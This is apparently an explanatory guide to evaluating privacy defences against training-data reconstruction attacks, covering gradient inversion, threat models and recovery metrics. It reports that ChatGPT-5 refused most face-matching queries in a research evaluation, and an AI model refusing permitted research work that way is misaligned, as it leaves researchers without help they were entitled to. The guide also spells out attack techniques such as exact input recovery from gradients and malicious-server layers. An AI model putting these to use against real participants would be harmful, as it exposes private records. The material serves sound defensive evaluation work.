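# How to evaluate defences against data reconstruction attacks

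## What reconstruction attacks recover and what defences change

A data reconstruction attack is an attempt to recover training records, such as photographs, medical scans or passages of text, in whole or in part from something a learning system releases. Developers often publish a model, or share the numbers that training produces, on the assumption that this does not reveal the training data. Researchers have used attacks to show that the assumption is unsafe, and have developed defences that change the training, change what is released or delete data afterwards. Evaluating a defence means measuring how much an attacker can still recover despite it, and how much accuracy is lost by using it.

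The models are functions with numerical parameters, also called weights. A neural network arranges its parameters in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights, adds constants called biases, and usually applies a simple non-linear function. For a batch of training records, the developer computes a loss, a number that grows with the model's errors, and then the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter. Training repeatedly moves every parameter a small step against its gradient to lower the loss. The gradient depends on the records in the batch, so every step puts some information about them into the parameters.

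In federated learning, participants keep their data and send gradients or weight updates to a server. In each round, the server sends out the parameters θ, each of n participants computes a gradient gᵢ on its own records, and the server replaces θ with θ − (α/n)(g₁ + … + gₙ), where α is the step size. In federated averaging, a variant, each participant takes several steps locally and returns the resulting weights. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister et al., 2020) mentions hospital data and text prediction on phones as applications. The designers of federated learning counted on the updates holding much less information than the data.

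### Three sources of leakage

Shared gradients are the most direct source for reconstructing data. Gradient inversion reconstructs data from the gradients or weight updates that a participant shares during training. The server is the obvious attacker because it routinely receives them.

A model can leak training data after training has ended. In *SoK*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the earliest such attack, model inversion, by Fredrikson and colleagues. The attacker picks a class, such as one person in a face-recognition model, starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the probability that the model assigns to that class. Later versions search only among the outputs of an image generator, so that the result looks like a real face. The result may still be a typical face of the class that matches no single training photograph, so some researchers do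 not count model inversion as full reconstruction. Attacks on language models can give clearer evidence of reconstruction. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the near-verbatim recovery of two entire copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model.

Comparing two versions of a model can reveal data that was deleted between them. In *TRACE* (2026), the attacker has a language model's weights from before and after the deletion of some text, but knows nothing about the text. The attack first lists the tokens (words or pieces of words) whose internal representation changed. It then assembles sequences from that list, preferring text that the old model rates as likely and the new model rates as less likely. With Llama 2 7B on a standard deletion benchmark, it recovered 90 to 96 percent of the deleted samples in full, depending on which of six deletion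 methods the developer had used. The setting is realistic because companies commonly keep old versions for audits and rollback. The difference between two versions is also roughly a sum of gradient steps, so attackers can apply gradient inversion to it. The attack in *WARP* (2025) does this after filtering out the part of the change that comes from records the model was meant to keep.

Reconstruction attacks recover training records, whereas membership inference decides whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. Wen and colleagues call reconstruction a search problem and membership inference a decision problem. A perfect reconstruction of the training data would show whether any given record was in it, but membership inference yields a reconstruction only if the attacker can list candidates that include the true records.

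An attacker who searches for training data without having the originals has no objective test of whether a plausible result is real. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) raises this objection but grants that deletion may be an exception, because the change in the model points to the deleted record. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) formalise the objection for one attack on the weights of two-layer networks. If the training data do not span the whole input space, infinitely many false training sets satisfy the attack's equations just as the true one does, and some are arbitrarily far from it. Only prior knowledge of what the data look like can then lead the attack to the true set. An evaluator can compare the attack's results with the true records. A high score therefore shows that the attack produced something close to the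 data, but not whether a real attacker could have distinguished it from the false results.

### Exact recovery by division

The simplest attack needs no search at all. Suppose that a network's first layer computes z = Ax + b from the input x. Row i of this equation is

zᵢ = Aᵢ₁x₁ + Aᵢ₂x₂ + … + bᵢ.

The parameters in row i affect the loss L only through zᵢ. Write δᵢ for ∂L/∂zᵢ, the rate at which the loss changes with zᵢ. The chain rule then gives

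∂L/∂bᵢ = δᵢ and ∂L/∂Aᵢⱼ = δᵢxⱼ.

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient cancels δᵢ and leaves xⱼ. If the server receives a bias gradient of 0.5 and a row gradient of (0.1, 0.4), the participant's input was (0.1/0.5, 0.4/0.5) = (0.2, 0.8). This works whenever some row has a non-zero δᵢ. The attacker doesn't need the label or the later layers, and doesn't guess anything about the data. Geiping and colleagues proved that applying the same reasoning layer by layer recovers the input of any network made of such fully connected layers.

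When a participant averages gradients over several records, division returns a weighted average of the inputs, with each record's δᵢ as its weight. If a second record (0.6, 0.4) also has δᵢ = 0.5, the averaged bias gradient is 0.5, the averaged row gradient is (0.2, 0.3), and their ratio is (0.4, 0.6), which is neither record. But if the second record leaves neuron i inactive, its δᵢ is zero, the averages become 0.25 and (0.05, 0.2), and division returns the first record, (0.2, 0.8), exactly. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARES* that a malicious server can exploit this by choosing the weights it sends out so that different records activate different neurons.

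Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at many positions in the image, so the simple division does not work on them. Many end with a fully connected layer, where division recovers the internal features that enter the layer, but the attacker still has to turn those features into an image.

### Gradient matching

For networks in general, attackers search for an input whose gradient resembles the one they observed. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, write the objective as

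minimise over x and y: D(∇L(x\*, y\*), ∇L(x, y)) + λω(x).

Here x\* and y\* are the private record and its label, ∇L(x\*, y\*) is the gradient the participant sent, and x and y are the attacker's guess. D measures the distance between two gradients. The term ω(x) penalises guesses that do not look like real data, and λ sets its weight. The attacker starts from random noise, computes the gradient this guess would produce, and adjusts the guess to reduce the total, often over thousands of steps. In many classification tasks the attacker can work out the label from the gradient beforehand, which leaves only x to find.

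Attacks differ mainly in D and ω. Early attacks used Euclidean distance for D and no penalty for ω. Geiping and colleagues compared only the directions of the two gradients, using the cosine of the angle between them, and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, showed that these choices amount to assumptions about probability. D encodes how the attacker thinks the defence has altered the gradient, and ω encodes what the attacker believes about the data. Euclidean distance, for instance, is the right choice against Gaussian noise. A D that doesn't match the defence weakens the attack, but the data are no safer from an attacker who chooses a better one.

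### What defences change

A regularisation defence changes the training objective, the labels or the architecture so that the model retains less recoverable detail. For example, a developer can modify the loss to keep the model from becoming nearly certain of its predictions on the training records. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, list changes to a model's loss or confidence among the common defences that have no formal guarantee.

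Perturbation defences leave the objective unchanged and alter gradients or outputs before release, for example by adding noise, clipping or pruning. Suppose the participant in the example above adds random noise and sends a bias gradient of 0.6 with a row gradient of (0.3, 0.3). Dividing the row gradient by the bias gradient now gives (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0.2, 0.8). A more sophisticated attack might still undo the alteration, which is how several published gradient defences failed.

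The perturbations with the firmest theoretical basis provide differential privacy (DP), which limits how much one record can change the distribution of what a system releases. If the same randomised training is run with and without a given person's record, any outcome has nearly the same probability in both runs. The parameter ε sets how close those probabilities must be, and a smaller ε means stronger protection but usually a less accurate model. The usual method is DP-SGD, a version of the step-by-step training described above (SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent). It clips each record's gradient, scaling it down if its length exceeds a limit, and then adds Gaussian noise. Clipping caps what any one record contributes, so that a known amount of noise can mask it. Clipping alone would not stop the division attack, because it scales the whole gradient and leaves the ratio unchanged.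 For example, halving the gradient turns 0.5 and (0.1, 0.4) into 0.25 and (0.05, 0.2), and the ratio is still (0.2, 0.8). One can also derive a formal bound on reconstruction from the DP guarantee.

Unlearning, the last defence to act, updates a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. The standard for comparison is a model retrained from scratch without those records, but retraining a large model is expensive, so most methods adjust the existing weights. Gradient ascent, for example, changes the weights to raise the model's loss on the records to be forgotten. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) would call removing the influence of specific records "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. For privacy, the narrower aim of untraining is enough.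 A retrained model may well classify a deleted record correctly because it learned from similar ones, so a correct answer on deleted data is not in itself a sign of failure.

Deletion can also create new leakage, which *TRACE* depends on, and the remaining records are at risk too. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) constructs tasks in which an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by requesting deletions, even when the system responds to each request with perfect retraining.

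### What a test can prove

An attack that recovers training records proves that the release leaks, unless chance or a biased test explains its success. A failed attack is harder to interpret. The release may leak little, the attack may be too weak, or the test may have looked at too few records or reported only an average (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026, *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*). True leakage is the highest success rate of any attack available to an attacker. An evaluator tries only a handful of these attacks, so the measured rate is a lower bound on true leakage, sampling error aside.

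Two attacks can differ greatly in how much they recover from the same network. Geiping and colleagues ran two matching attacks on the same 100 small images and scored the results in decibels, where a higher figure means a closer copy. On a trained ResNet, a common type of image classifier, the older Euclidean attack averaged 6.9 and failed completely, while their cosine attack averaged 14.0 and produced recognisable pictures. On a small untrained network, the Euclidean attack did better, scoring 46.3 against 18.0 for the cosine attack. An evaluator who ran only one attack would have understated the leakage from one of the networks.

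The definition of success matters as much as the attack. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) estimates the probability of an exact continuation at zero, but the probability of one within five edits at 0.86. The study of production models calls its results a loose lower bound on memorisation, because it mostly ran one attempt per book from the opening lines. It also declines to call any of its four models more robust than another. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy authorities, similarly held in a 2024 opinion on AI models that a model which withstands the known attacks has shown resistance only to those attacks.

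Evaluators therefore look for the worst case, a phrase with three senses that are easy to confuse.

The worst case over attacks is the leakage under the strongest attack available. Balunović and colleagues define an ideal version of this attack, in which an optimal adversary knows the distribution of the data and how the defence alters gradients, and picks the guess most likely to lie within a set distance of the true record. Real evaluations can only approximate this adversary, and the approximation becomes outdated. The EDPB (2026) notes in its draft guidelines on anonymisation that re-identification typically becomes more likely over time, as techniques improve and more outside information becomes available.

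Even for that optimal adversary, the measure is average success over records drawn from the data distribution, which can hide severe leakage for one person. A defence that fully exposes one record in 50,000 and protects all the others leaks 0.002 percent on average. Aerni and colleagues argue that an individual cares about the worst case over records, which is the leakage of the most exposed record. The EDPB's draft likewise treats a dataset as legally anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it.

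The worst case depends on when the attacker looks. Balunović and colleagues found that models are especially vulnerable early in training, so a defence can pass a test on the final model alone even if it failed to protect the data in the first rounds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) points out that the standard analysis of DP-SGD covers this case by assuming an attacker who sees every intermediate model. That assumption fits a server in federated learning, but it may overstate the danger from someone who downloads only the finished weights.

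## Deciding what attacker the defence must withstand

A defence can stop one attacker and fail against another, so an evaluator has to choose a threat model before running any attack. A threat model states what the attacker sees, already knows, can alter and wants. Wen and colleagues classify attackers by training type, model access and dataset access. Training type is static if the attacker wants the fixed dataset used to train one model, and dynamic if the attacker wants the records that caused a model to change. Model access is black-box if the attacker can only send queries and read the answers, and white-box if the attacker has the architecture, the parameters and sometimes the gradients. For dataset access, the attacker may have no data, data from a similar distribution (such as faces in general) or data from the same distribution (such as images of the target person). The taxonomy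 doesn't cover whether the attacker can alter the model during training or knows how the defence works, both of which matter when testing a defence.

### What the attacker sees

Anyone who has the weights can compute every answer that a query would return. The best attack on the weights is therefore at least as good as the best attack through queries, but a particular attack may fail to use the extra information. Wen and colleagues ran the same attacks on image classifiers and on copies built only from the classifiers' answers. The stronger attacks did better on the originals, but some others gained nothing from the real weights. They also trained a face classifier on a dataset in which some images had a black square in one corner, a pattern that the model memorises strongly. Only some of the attacks reconstructed the square. An evaluator can plant such a pattern to check that an attack draws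 on the model at all.

Minor items in a release can matter a great deal. Batch-normalisation layers, for example, rescale their inputs using the mean and variance of the current batch, and store running averages of both. The DeepInversion attack searches for images that reproduce the stored averages. When Wen and colleagues tried it on a model whose batch-normalisation layers they had kept fixed during training, the Fréchet Inception Distance between the reconstructed and real images rose from 235 to 312 for 20,000 faces (lower means more alike). *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) treats everything on the server or in transit as open to the attacker, including configuration files and batch-normalisation statistics.

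In federated averaging, an update combines the gradients of several local steps, so the attacker has to simulate the local training to match it. An evaluation should assume that the attacker knows the local training settings, because the server often sets them itself. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of this knowledge on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with five passes over the local data in batches of 16. The attack scored 14.9 decibels when the server knew the local step size, batch size and number of passes, 12.2 when it guessed them wrongly, and 11.0 when it treated the update as a single gradient. Guo and colleagues call even the best results unsatisfactory and conclude that multi-step training by itself resists an observing server, but Geiping and colleagues obtained recognisable pictures at an average of 14.0 decibels on other small images.

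Some attackers see successive versions of a model, such as those before and after a deletion. In Wen and colleagues' benchmark, one attack could only query a face classifier before and after an update, but it had data from the same distribution. It reached 13.2 decibels, while an early gradient-matching attack with white-box access and no data reached only 11.0.

The names for levels of access are not standard. *Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) uses "black box" for an attacker who sees all the final parameters, which Wen and colleagues would call white-box access. A threat model is clearer if it lists what the attacker receives.

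### What data the attacker holds

Attackers who search with an image generator need outside data to train it. Wen and colleagues replaced the training data of several generators with a different collection of the same kind, such as another set of faces, and the attacks became only moderately less effective. A developer therefore can't rely for protection on outsiders lacking data from the same source as the private data, because a public collection may serve nearly as well.

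A generator can also make an attack look better than it is. Guo and colleagues gave one generator-based attack the correct label and replaced the real gradient with random noise. The attack still produced convincing images of the right class, so the label and the generator were enough to produce them. To measure leakage, an evaluator therefore needs a prior-only baseline, the best reconstruction possible without access to the release. Cummings and colleagues describe this baseline as a second attacker with the same knowledge but no access to the release. Only the difference between the two attackers' results counts as leakage.

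The most extreme attacker knows all records but one, and formal bounds on reconstruction often assume this attacker. Wen and colleagues leave it out of their benchmark because they consider it too far from common settings. Cummings and colleagues accept that the definition of differential privacy most naturally covers this attacker, but argue that in many settings the assumption is far too strong to guide the choice of ε.

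Their example is a synthetic version of about 166,000 birth records from 2014, which Israel's Ministry of Health released in 2024 with ε = 9.98. They describe three plausible attackers. A health organisation holds complete records of its own members and might try to reconstruct the other records. A chain of baby shops can infer a child's sex and birth date from purchases and might want the other columns. A curious neighbour or journalist has access only to published statistics. An evaluator who considers just one of these attackers may miss the most dangerous.

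### Whether the server alters the model

An honest-but-curious (or passive) server follows the training protocol and studies the updates it receives. A malicious (or active) server changes the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more about the training data.

Besides choosing weights that separate the records in a batch, as in *ARES*, an altering server can insert a layer in which every neuron measures the same feature, such as brightness, and each neuron has its own cutoff. Suppose a batch holds three images with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the cutoffs are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. All three images activate neuron 1, and only the two brighter ones activate neuron 2. The server gives the neurons identical outgoing weights, so an image contributes equally to the gradient of every neuron it activates. Subtracting neuron 2's gradients from neuron 1's then leaves only the darkest image,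 and division recovers it exactly:

x = (weight gradient₁ − weight gradient₂) / (bias gradient₁ − bias gradient₂).

The attack fails only for images that fall between the same two cutoffs as another image. With 1,000 cutoffs, Guo and colleagues recovered 60 or 61 of 64 images even when the participant averaged all 64 in one batch.

Participants agree on the architecture in advance, so they would notice an extra layer. Newer attacks alter only the weights. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) tests whether participants can notice these too. Each participant checks the weights for improbable patterns, such as nearly identical rows, and compares the losses and gradients its data produce under the new model with those under the previous one. The checks caught all four attacks every time in 22 configurations.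 They flagged fewer than 1 percent of harmless rounds in 19 of those configurations, but 34 percent in the worst. With more lenient thresholds, that figure fell to 4 percent and the checks still caught nearly every attack.

*Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that altering servers are no serious threat to practical federated learning when detection is in place. Guo and colleagues also consider such attacks impractical because participants can detect them. The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because Carletti and colleagues ran the four attacks as published, and none had been designed to evade the new checks. An earlier detection measure, which looked for single records that dominate the gradient, failed against an attack designed to avoid such dominance. Detection also protects only participants who run the checks and stop before sending an update.

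### Why a secret defence earns no credit

The evaluator should assume that the attacker knows the defence's algorithm and settings, though not the random numbers it draws. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, cryptographers likewise require a system to stay secure when everything about it except the key is public.

In federated learning, it is realistic to assume that the attacker knows the defence, because the server often distributes the training code that every participant runs. Many defences also leave visible traces. For example, pruning sets many entries of a gradient to exactly zero, and clipping gives many gradients the same length. An attacker who recognises the alteration can adjust the attack, for instance by comparing only the entries that pruning left unchanged.

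Secrecy also cannot be restored once it is lost. A server can store updates for years, and if a former employee then describes the defence, every stored update becomes open to an adaptive attack. An evaluator cannot measure how likely that is, so the result of a test that assumes the attacker doesn't know the defence has no clear meaning. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its guarantee holds even if the developer publishes the algorithm and the noise level.

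### How far realistic conditions weaken attacks

Some attacks have looked powerful because researchers gave them information that a real attacker might lack. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues assumed knowledge of the private batch's labels and batch-normalisation statistics, neither of which participants have to share. When the attacker had to estimate the statistics, the reconstructions of a batch of 16 small images lost detail, and a single high-resolution photograph was unrecognisable. Withholding the labels also made the reconstructions worse. An attacker can often tell from the gradient which classes are present, but not how many images belong to each.

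Huang and colleagues nonetheless gave the attacker both advantages when they tested defences. Earlier work had suggested pruning more than 70 percent of the gradient entries, smallest first, because this defeated the attack of the time. Against the stronger attack, pruning 70 percent made almost no difference. For single images, the average perceptual distance from the original (lower means a closer copy) was 0.22 with pruning and 0.19 without. Images were still recognisable with 90 percent pruned. A weaker attacker would have made less pruning look sufficient, but Huang and colleagues concluded that stopping this attack might require pruning 99.9 percent, which reduced the model's accuracy from 93.4 to 83.6 percent.

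One of the two assumptions later turned out to be less generous than it seemed. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, point out that participants who share their running averages also reveal the statistics of the private batch. By default,

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × batch mean.

The server sent out the old average and receives the new one, so it can compute the batch mean as 10 × new − 9 × old. If the average moves from 2.0 to 2.3, the batch mean is 23 − 18 = 5. This works when the participant takes one local step and the server knows the mixing rate.

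Valadi and colleagues found that an observing server usually fails to reconstruct images from modern image models, even with improved attacks. In their main test, the model update came from a single local step on one image, and the attacker knew the correct label. They drew five photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and picked the one that an attack recovered best from Swin-T, the model that had leaked most in preliminary trials. They then attacked five modern classifiers at a resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, with 30 runs per model and a search over the attack's settings. The scores below measure structural similarity (SSIM), on which identical images score 1.

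| Model | SSIM | What the reconstruction showed |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.387 | Coarse structure and colours |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.343 | Weak traces of overall colour |
| SwinV2-T | 0.338 | Weak traces of overall colour |
| MaxViT-T | 0.214 | Almost only noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.017 | Almost only noise |

Matching colours raise an SSIM score, so the researchers also judged the images by eye. Adding a second image to the batch reduced Swin-T's score to 0.108 and left almost nothing but noise. Three object detectors, YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR, also resisted reconstruction when participants trained them in the normal way. Valadi and colleagues conclude that this kind of reconstruction is unlikely in modern configurations optimised for performance, even at batch size one.

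Small design choices changed how much a model leaked. A ResNet-18 that normalises before each convolution leaked recognisable content from batches of 16 small images, but one that normalises afterwards did not. Swin-T and SwinV2-T both leaked accurate copies once the researchers had adapted them to small images. A result for one configuration is therefore weak evidence about another, even within the same family of models.

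To help distinguish real resistance from a poor search, Valadi and colleagues devised a check that needs less computation. They moved in small steps from random noise towards the true image, testing at each point whether the step towards the truth reduced the mismatch in gradients more than ten random steps of equal length. For the detectors in normal training, at least one random step did better 88 to 97 percent of the time, so the mismatch gives an attacker starting from noise almost no guidance towards the image. At 224 × 224 pixels, the random steps were too weak to beat the step towards the truth for any model, including those that resisted attack. The check therefore adds no support to the ImageNet results, which rest on the failed attacks alone.

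The study has several limits. It used one target image per setting, and that image was chosen using Swin-T, which may have made the other models look safer. It excluded servers that tamper with training and attacks that use learned knowledge of images. Valadi and colleagues cite one such attack, GradViT, which uses statistics from a separate pretrained network to reconstruct 224 × 224 images from the gradients of vision transformers, the family that includes ViT-B/16. They don't claim that their results carry over to text or tables, and they also exclude common medical-imaging set-ups, because the small convolutional networks and low-resolution images used there resemble the configurations that leaked.

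Overstating the danger also does harm. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The privacy regulator concluded that the local weights might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended. The pilot used tabular data, so the evidence on images could not have shown whether the patient data was at risk.

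### Using a worst-case and a realistic attacker together

An evaluator needs a worst-case attacker to judge the defence and a realistic attacker to estimate the risk in one deployment. The worst-case test comes first and uses a configuration where the attack succeeds without the defence. If an attack fails on an undefended ViT-B/16, its failure on a defended one is no evidence that the defence works.

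The evaluator then weakens the attacker one assumption at a time and records which change stops the attack. Each change must correspond to a condition that the deployment can enforce, such as a minimum batch size. "The server operator is trustworthy" does not qualify, because no participant can check it. The report should give the results for both the original attacker and the realistic one, and list the conditions that the realistic result depends on. If a condition no longer holds or a better attack appears, the evaluator has to repeat the test.

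Suppose six hospitals train a small convolutional network to detect pneumonia in low-resolution chest X-rays, and a contractor runs the server. Each hospital clips its update and adds noise before sending it. A threat model for testing this defence could look like this.

| Choice | Worst-case attacker | Realistic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The contractor, with help from one hospital | The contractor alone |
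| What needs protection | All X-rays of any one patient | The same |
| Target | A patient whom the attacker chooses | Any patient |
| What the attacker sees | Every hospital's separate updates and batch-normalisation statistics, and the final model | The same, except that the statistics stay in the hospitals |
| Data held | X-rays from the same distribution, and the batch's labels | Public X-ray collections, and labels inferred from the updates |
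| Server's conduct | Alters the weights and adapts to the hospitals' checks | Follows the protocol, because every hospital checks each model |
| Local training | One image and one step per update | At least 32 images per batch and several steps, with settings known to the server |
| Knowledge of the defence | Algorithm, clipping limit and noise level, but not the random draws | The same |
| Success | A closer match to a patient's X-ray than the prior-only baseline achieves | The same |

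The hospitals cannot rely on the findings for modern ImageNet models, because their network resembles those that leaked. They should first run both attackers without the noise to confirm that the attacks work. If the noise then stops only the realistic attacker, patients' privacy also depends on the batch size, the local statistics and the checks on each model, so the consortium should write all three into its protocol. If it later publishes the model, it has to add a column for outsiders who have the final weights but never saw an update.

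## Measuring how much of the data was recovered

After running an attack, an evaluator has to measure how closely the reconstructions match the true records. The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In one experiment described below, a model seemed to leak either about half or about twice as much as an undefended one, depending on which classifier scored the same images.

Wen and colleagues set four requirements for a measure of reconstruction. It should give a number that doesn't depend on anyone's impression (quantifiability) and always give the same number for the same two datasets (consistency). It should reflect how closely individual reconstructions match individual records (precision) and how much of the dataset the attack recovered (diversity). No common measure meets all four requirements, so evaluators have to combine several.

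### Comparing images pixel by pixel

The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared difference between each of the n pixel values xᵢ of the original and the corresponding value x̂ᵢ of the reconstruction:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), the source of the decibel figures in the earlier sections, is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² / MSE),

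where M is the largest possible pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every pixel is off by 0.1, the MSE is 0.01 and the PSNR is 20 decibels. Reducing the MSE tenfold adds 10 decibels.

Both measures give every pixel the same weight, but private information often occupies a small part of an image. Suppose a licence plate covers 1 percent of a photograph. If a reconstruction is perfect except on the plate, where every pixel is off by 0.5, its MSE is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 and its PSNR is 26 decibels. If instead the plate is perfect and every other pixel is off by 0.1, the MSE is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 and the PSNR is 20 decibels. The image with the unreadable plate therefore gets the better PSNR.

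Azizian and Bajić (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Autoencoder for Collaborative Object Detection*, showed that an image with a higher score in decibels can reveal less private information. They used a photograph that shows a face and a licence plate. Adding noise everywhere except on the face and the plate produced an image that scored 28.0 decibels and left both exposed. Adding noise only to the face and the plate hid both, but the image scored 41.4 decibels. They therefore measured recognition directly. For faces, they built a gallery with one photo of each of 1,680 people and counted how often the gallery photo closest to a reconstructed image showed the right person. They applied a similar test to licence plates.

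The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images. For windows x and y with mean brightness μ, variance σ² and covariance σₓᵧ, it is

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)],

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the ratio stable. The score for an image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. The factors with c₁ compare brightness, and those with c₂ compare contrast and pattern. If both windows are smooth, the variances and the covariance are close to zero and the pattern term is close to 1, so a blurred reconstruction gets credit for every plain area of the original.

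SSIM can score poor reconstructions higher than better ones. Wen and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on 20,000 celebrity faces. Reconstructions from the three attacks that search with an image generator looked best, but their SSIM scores were only 0.161 to 0.167. DeepDream, which doesn't use a generator, scored 0.346, although Wen and colleagues call its results poor. It penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and the resulting smoothness may explain part of its score.

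Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes the original and reconstructed images through a neural network trained on other pictures and compares the internal features at several layers. Lower values mean more similar images. A slight shift in an image can greatly raise the MSE but usually changes these features less. However, the network was not trained to detect private content, so LPIPS can also rate an unrecognisable image as closer to the original than a recognisable one.

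### Comparing the scores with human judgement

*Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such scores predict what people can recognise. The study used five datasets, covering everyday objects, faces and dog breeds, with four gradient inversion attacks and 14 classifiers per dataset. For everyday objects, annotators chose from a list of classes or answered "none". For faces and dogs, they saw the original next to a reconstruction and said whether both showed the same person or breed. Some pairs were deliberately mismatched to reduce bias. Five people judged each image, and the majority answer was used.

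The researchers then ranked 14 classifiers from most to least leaky, once by human judgement and once by each measure. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On the small photographs of CIFAR-100, τ was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS. The Fréchet distance, explained below, scored highest of the standard measures, at 0.56. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.29 means that SSIM ranked about 65 percent of the pairs of classifiers the same way people did, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Someone who used SSIM alone to choose the safer of two classifiers would have picked the one that leaked more about a third of the time.

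Sun and colleagues also trained a network on the annotators' answers. Its scores agreed with people much better, even for datasets and attacks that were not in its training data. However, training it requires labelled reconstructions.

Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. An annotator who recognises a dog in a blurred picture has identified the class, but the attack may not have recovered that particular photograph. A reconstructed X-ray that means nothing to a layperson may still be usable by a radiologist, or by software that matches patients.

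### How attack accuracy overstates and understates leakage

In model inversion there may be no single photograph to compare a reconstruction with, so researchers usually report attack accuracy. A separate classifier E, here called the evaluator model, labels each reconstruction, and

attack accuracy = (reconstructions that E assigns to the targeted class) / (all reconstructions).

E is usually trained on the same private data as the model under attack. A related measure, feature distance, is the distance between the features that such a network computes for a reconstruction and the average features of the class's real images. Both results depend on the network, and neither reflects diversity, so an attack that returns the same good image of a person 50 times gets full credit for each copy.

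The evaluator model can also be wrong. Wen and colleagues produced images that look like random noise, yet the evaluator model assigned them to the targeted class with more than 90 percent confidence. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, argue that such errors are common and have a systematic cause. An attack searches for any image that the target model scores highly, and it can find one that does not resemble the person. Such an image often fools the evaluator model too, because that model is trained on the same data for the same task.

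To test this explanation, they collected reconstructions that did not show the targeted person. An evaluator model accepted 89 percent of them as the target. When the researchers gave it the same number of real photographs of strangers, each paired with a random identity, it accepted only 0.9 percent. The errors therefore come from something the attack puts into the images, not from the evaluator accepting almost any face.

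Ho and colleagues then rescored 27 combinations of attack, model and data with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that takes both images and text. It saw each reconstruction next to four real images of the target and answered whether they showed the same individual. In one case, the Plug-and-Play attack, which searches with a face generator, had an attack accuracy of 91.4 percent against a ResNet-18. Gemini accepted only 28.4 percent of the same images. The evaluator model had accepted 94.6 percent of the images that Gemini accepted and 90.1 percent of those it rejected, so its accuracy breaks down as

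0.284 × 0.946 + 0.716 × 0.901 = 0.269 + 0.645 = 0.914.

About 65 of the 91 percentage points are false positives according to Gemini's labels. The evaluator model's output hardly depended on whether the image resembled the person. In the worst of the 27 cases, it accepted more than 99 percent of the images that Gemini rejected. No attack reached 80 percent when measured with Gemini.

False positives also distort comparisons between models. A MaxViT classifier leaked 11.9 points less than the ResNet-18 when measured by attack accuracy, but 1.8 points more by Gemini's count.

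On pairs of real photographs, Gemini correctly matched photographs of the same person 93.8 percent of the time and wrongly matched photographs of different people 4.4 percent of the time. If those rates hold for reconstructions, the true share p in the ResNet-18 case satisfies 0.284 = 0.938p + 0.044(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.27. The correction is small, so Gemini's known errors can't explain the gap. Its error rates on blurred or artificial faces may be higher, although Ho and colleagues report that its judgements agree well with people's. ChatGPT-5 was unsuitable for this task because it refused more than three quarters of the queries.

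Attack accuracy can also be wrong in the opposite direction. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, scored the same saved images with two evaluator models of the same architecture, one trained normally and the other adversarially. An adversarially trained model learns from images with small alterations designed to fool it, so it relies more on features that people can see. The table gives results for three ResNet-152 face classifiers, two of which were also adversarially trained. The last column gives the distance between the reconstructions and real photographs of the target in the feature space of FaceNet, a face-recognition network.

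| Classifier under attack | Attack accuracy, standard evaluator model | Attack accuracy, adversarially trained evaluator model | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.823 | 0.463 | 0.806 |
| Weaker adversarial training | 0.676 | 0.934 | 0.758 |
| Stronger adversarial training | 0.430 | 0.901 | 0.849 |

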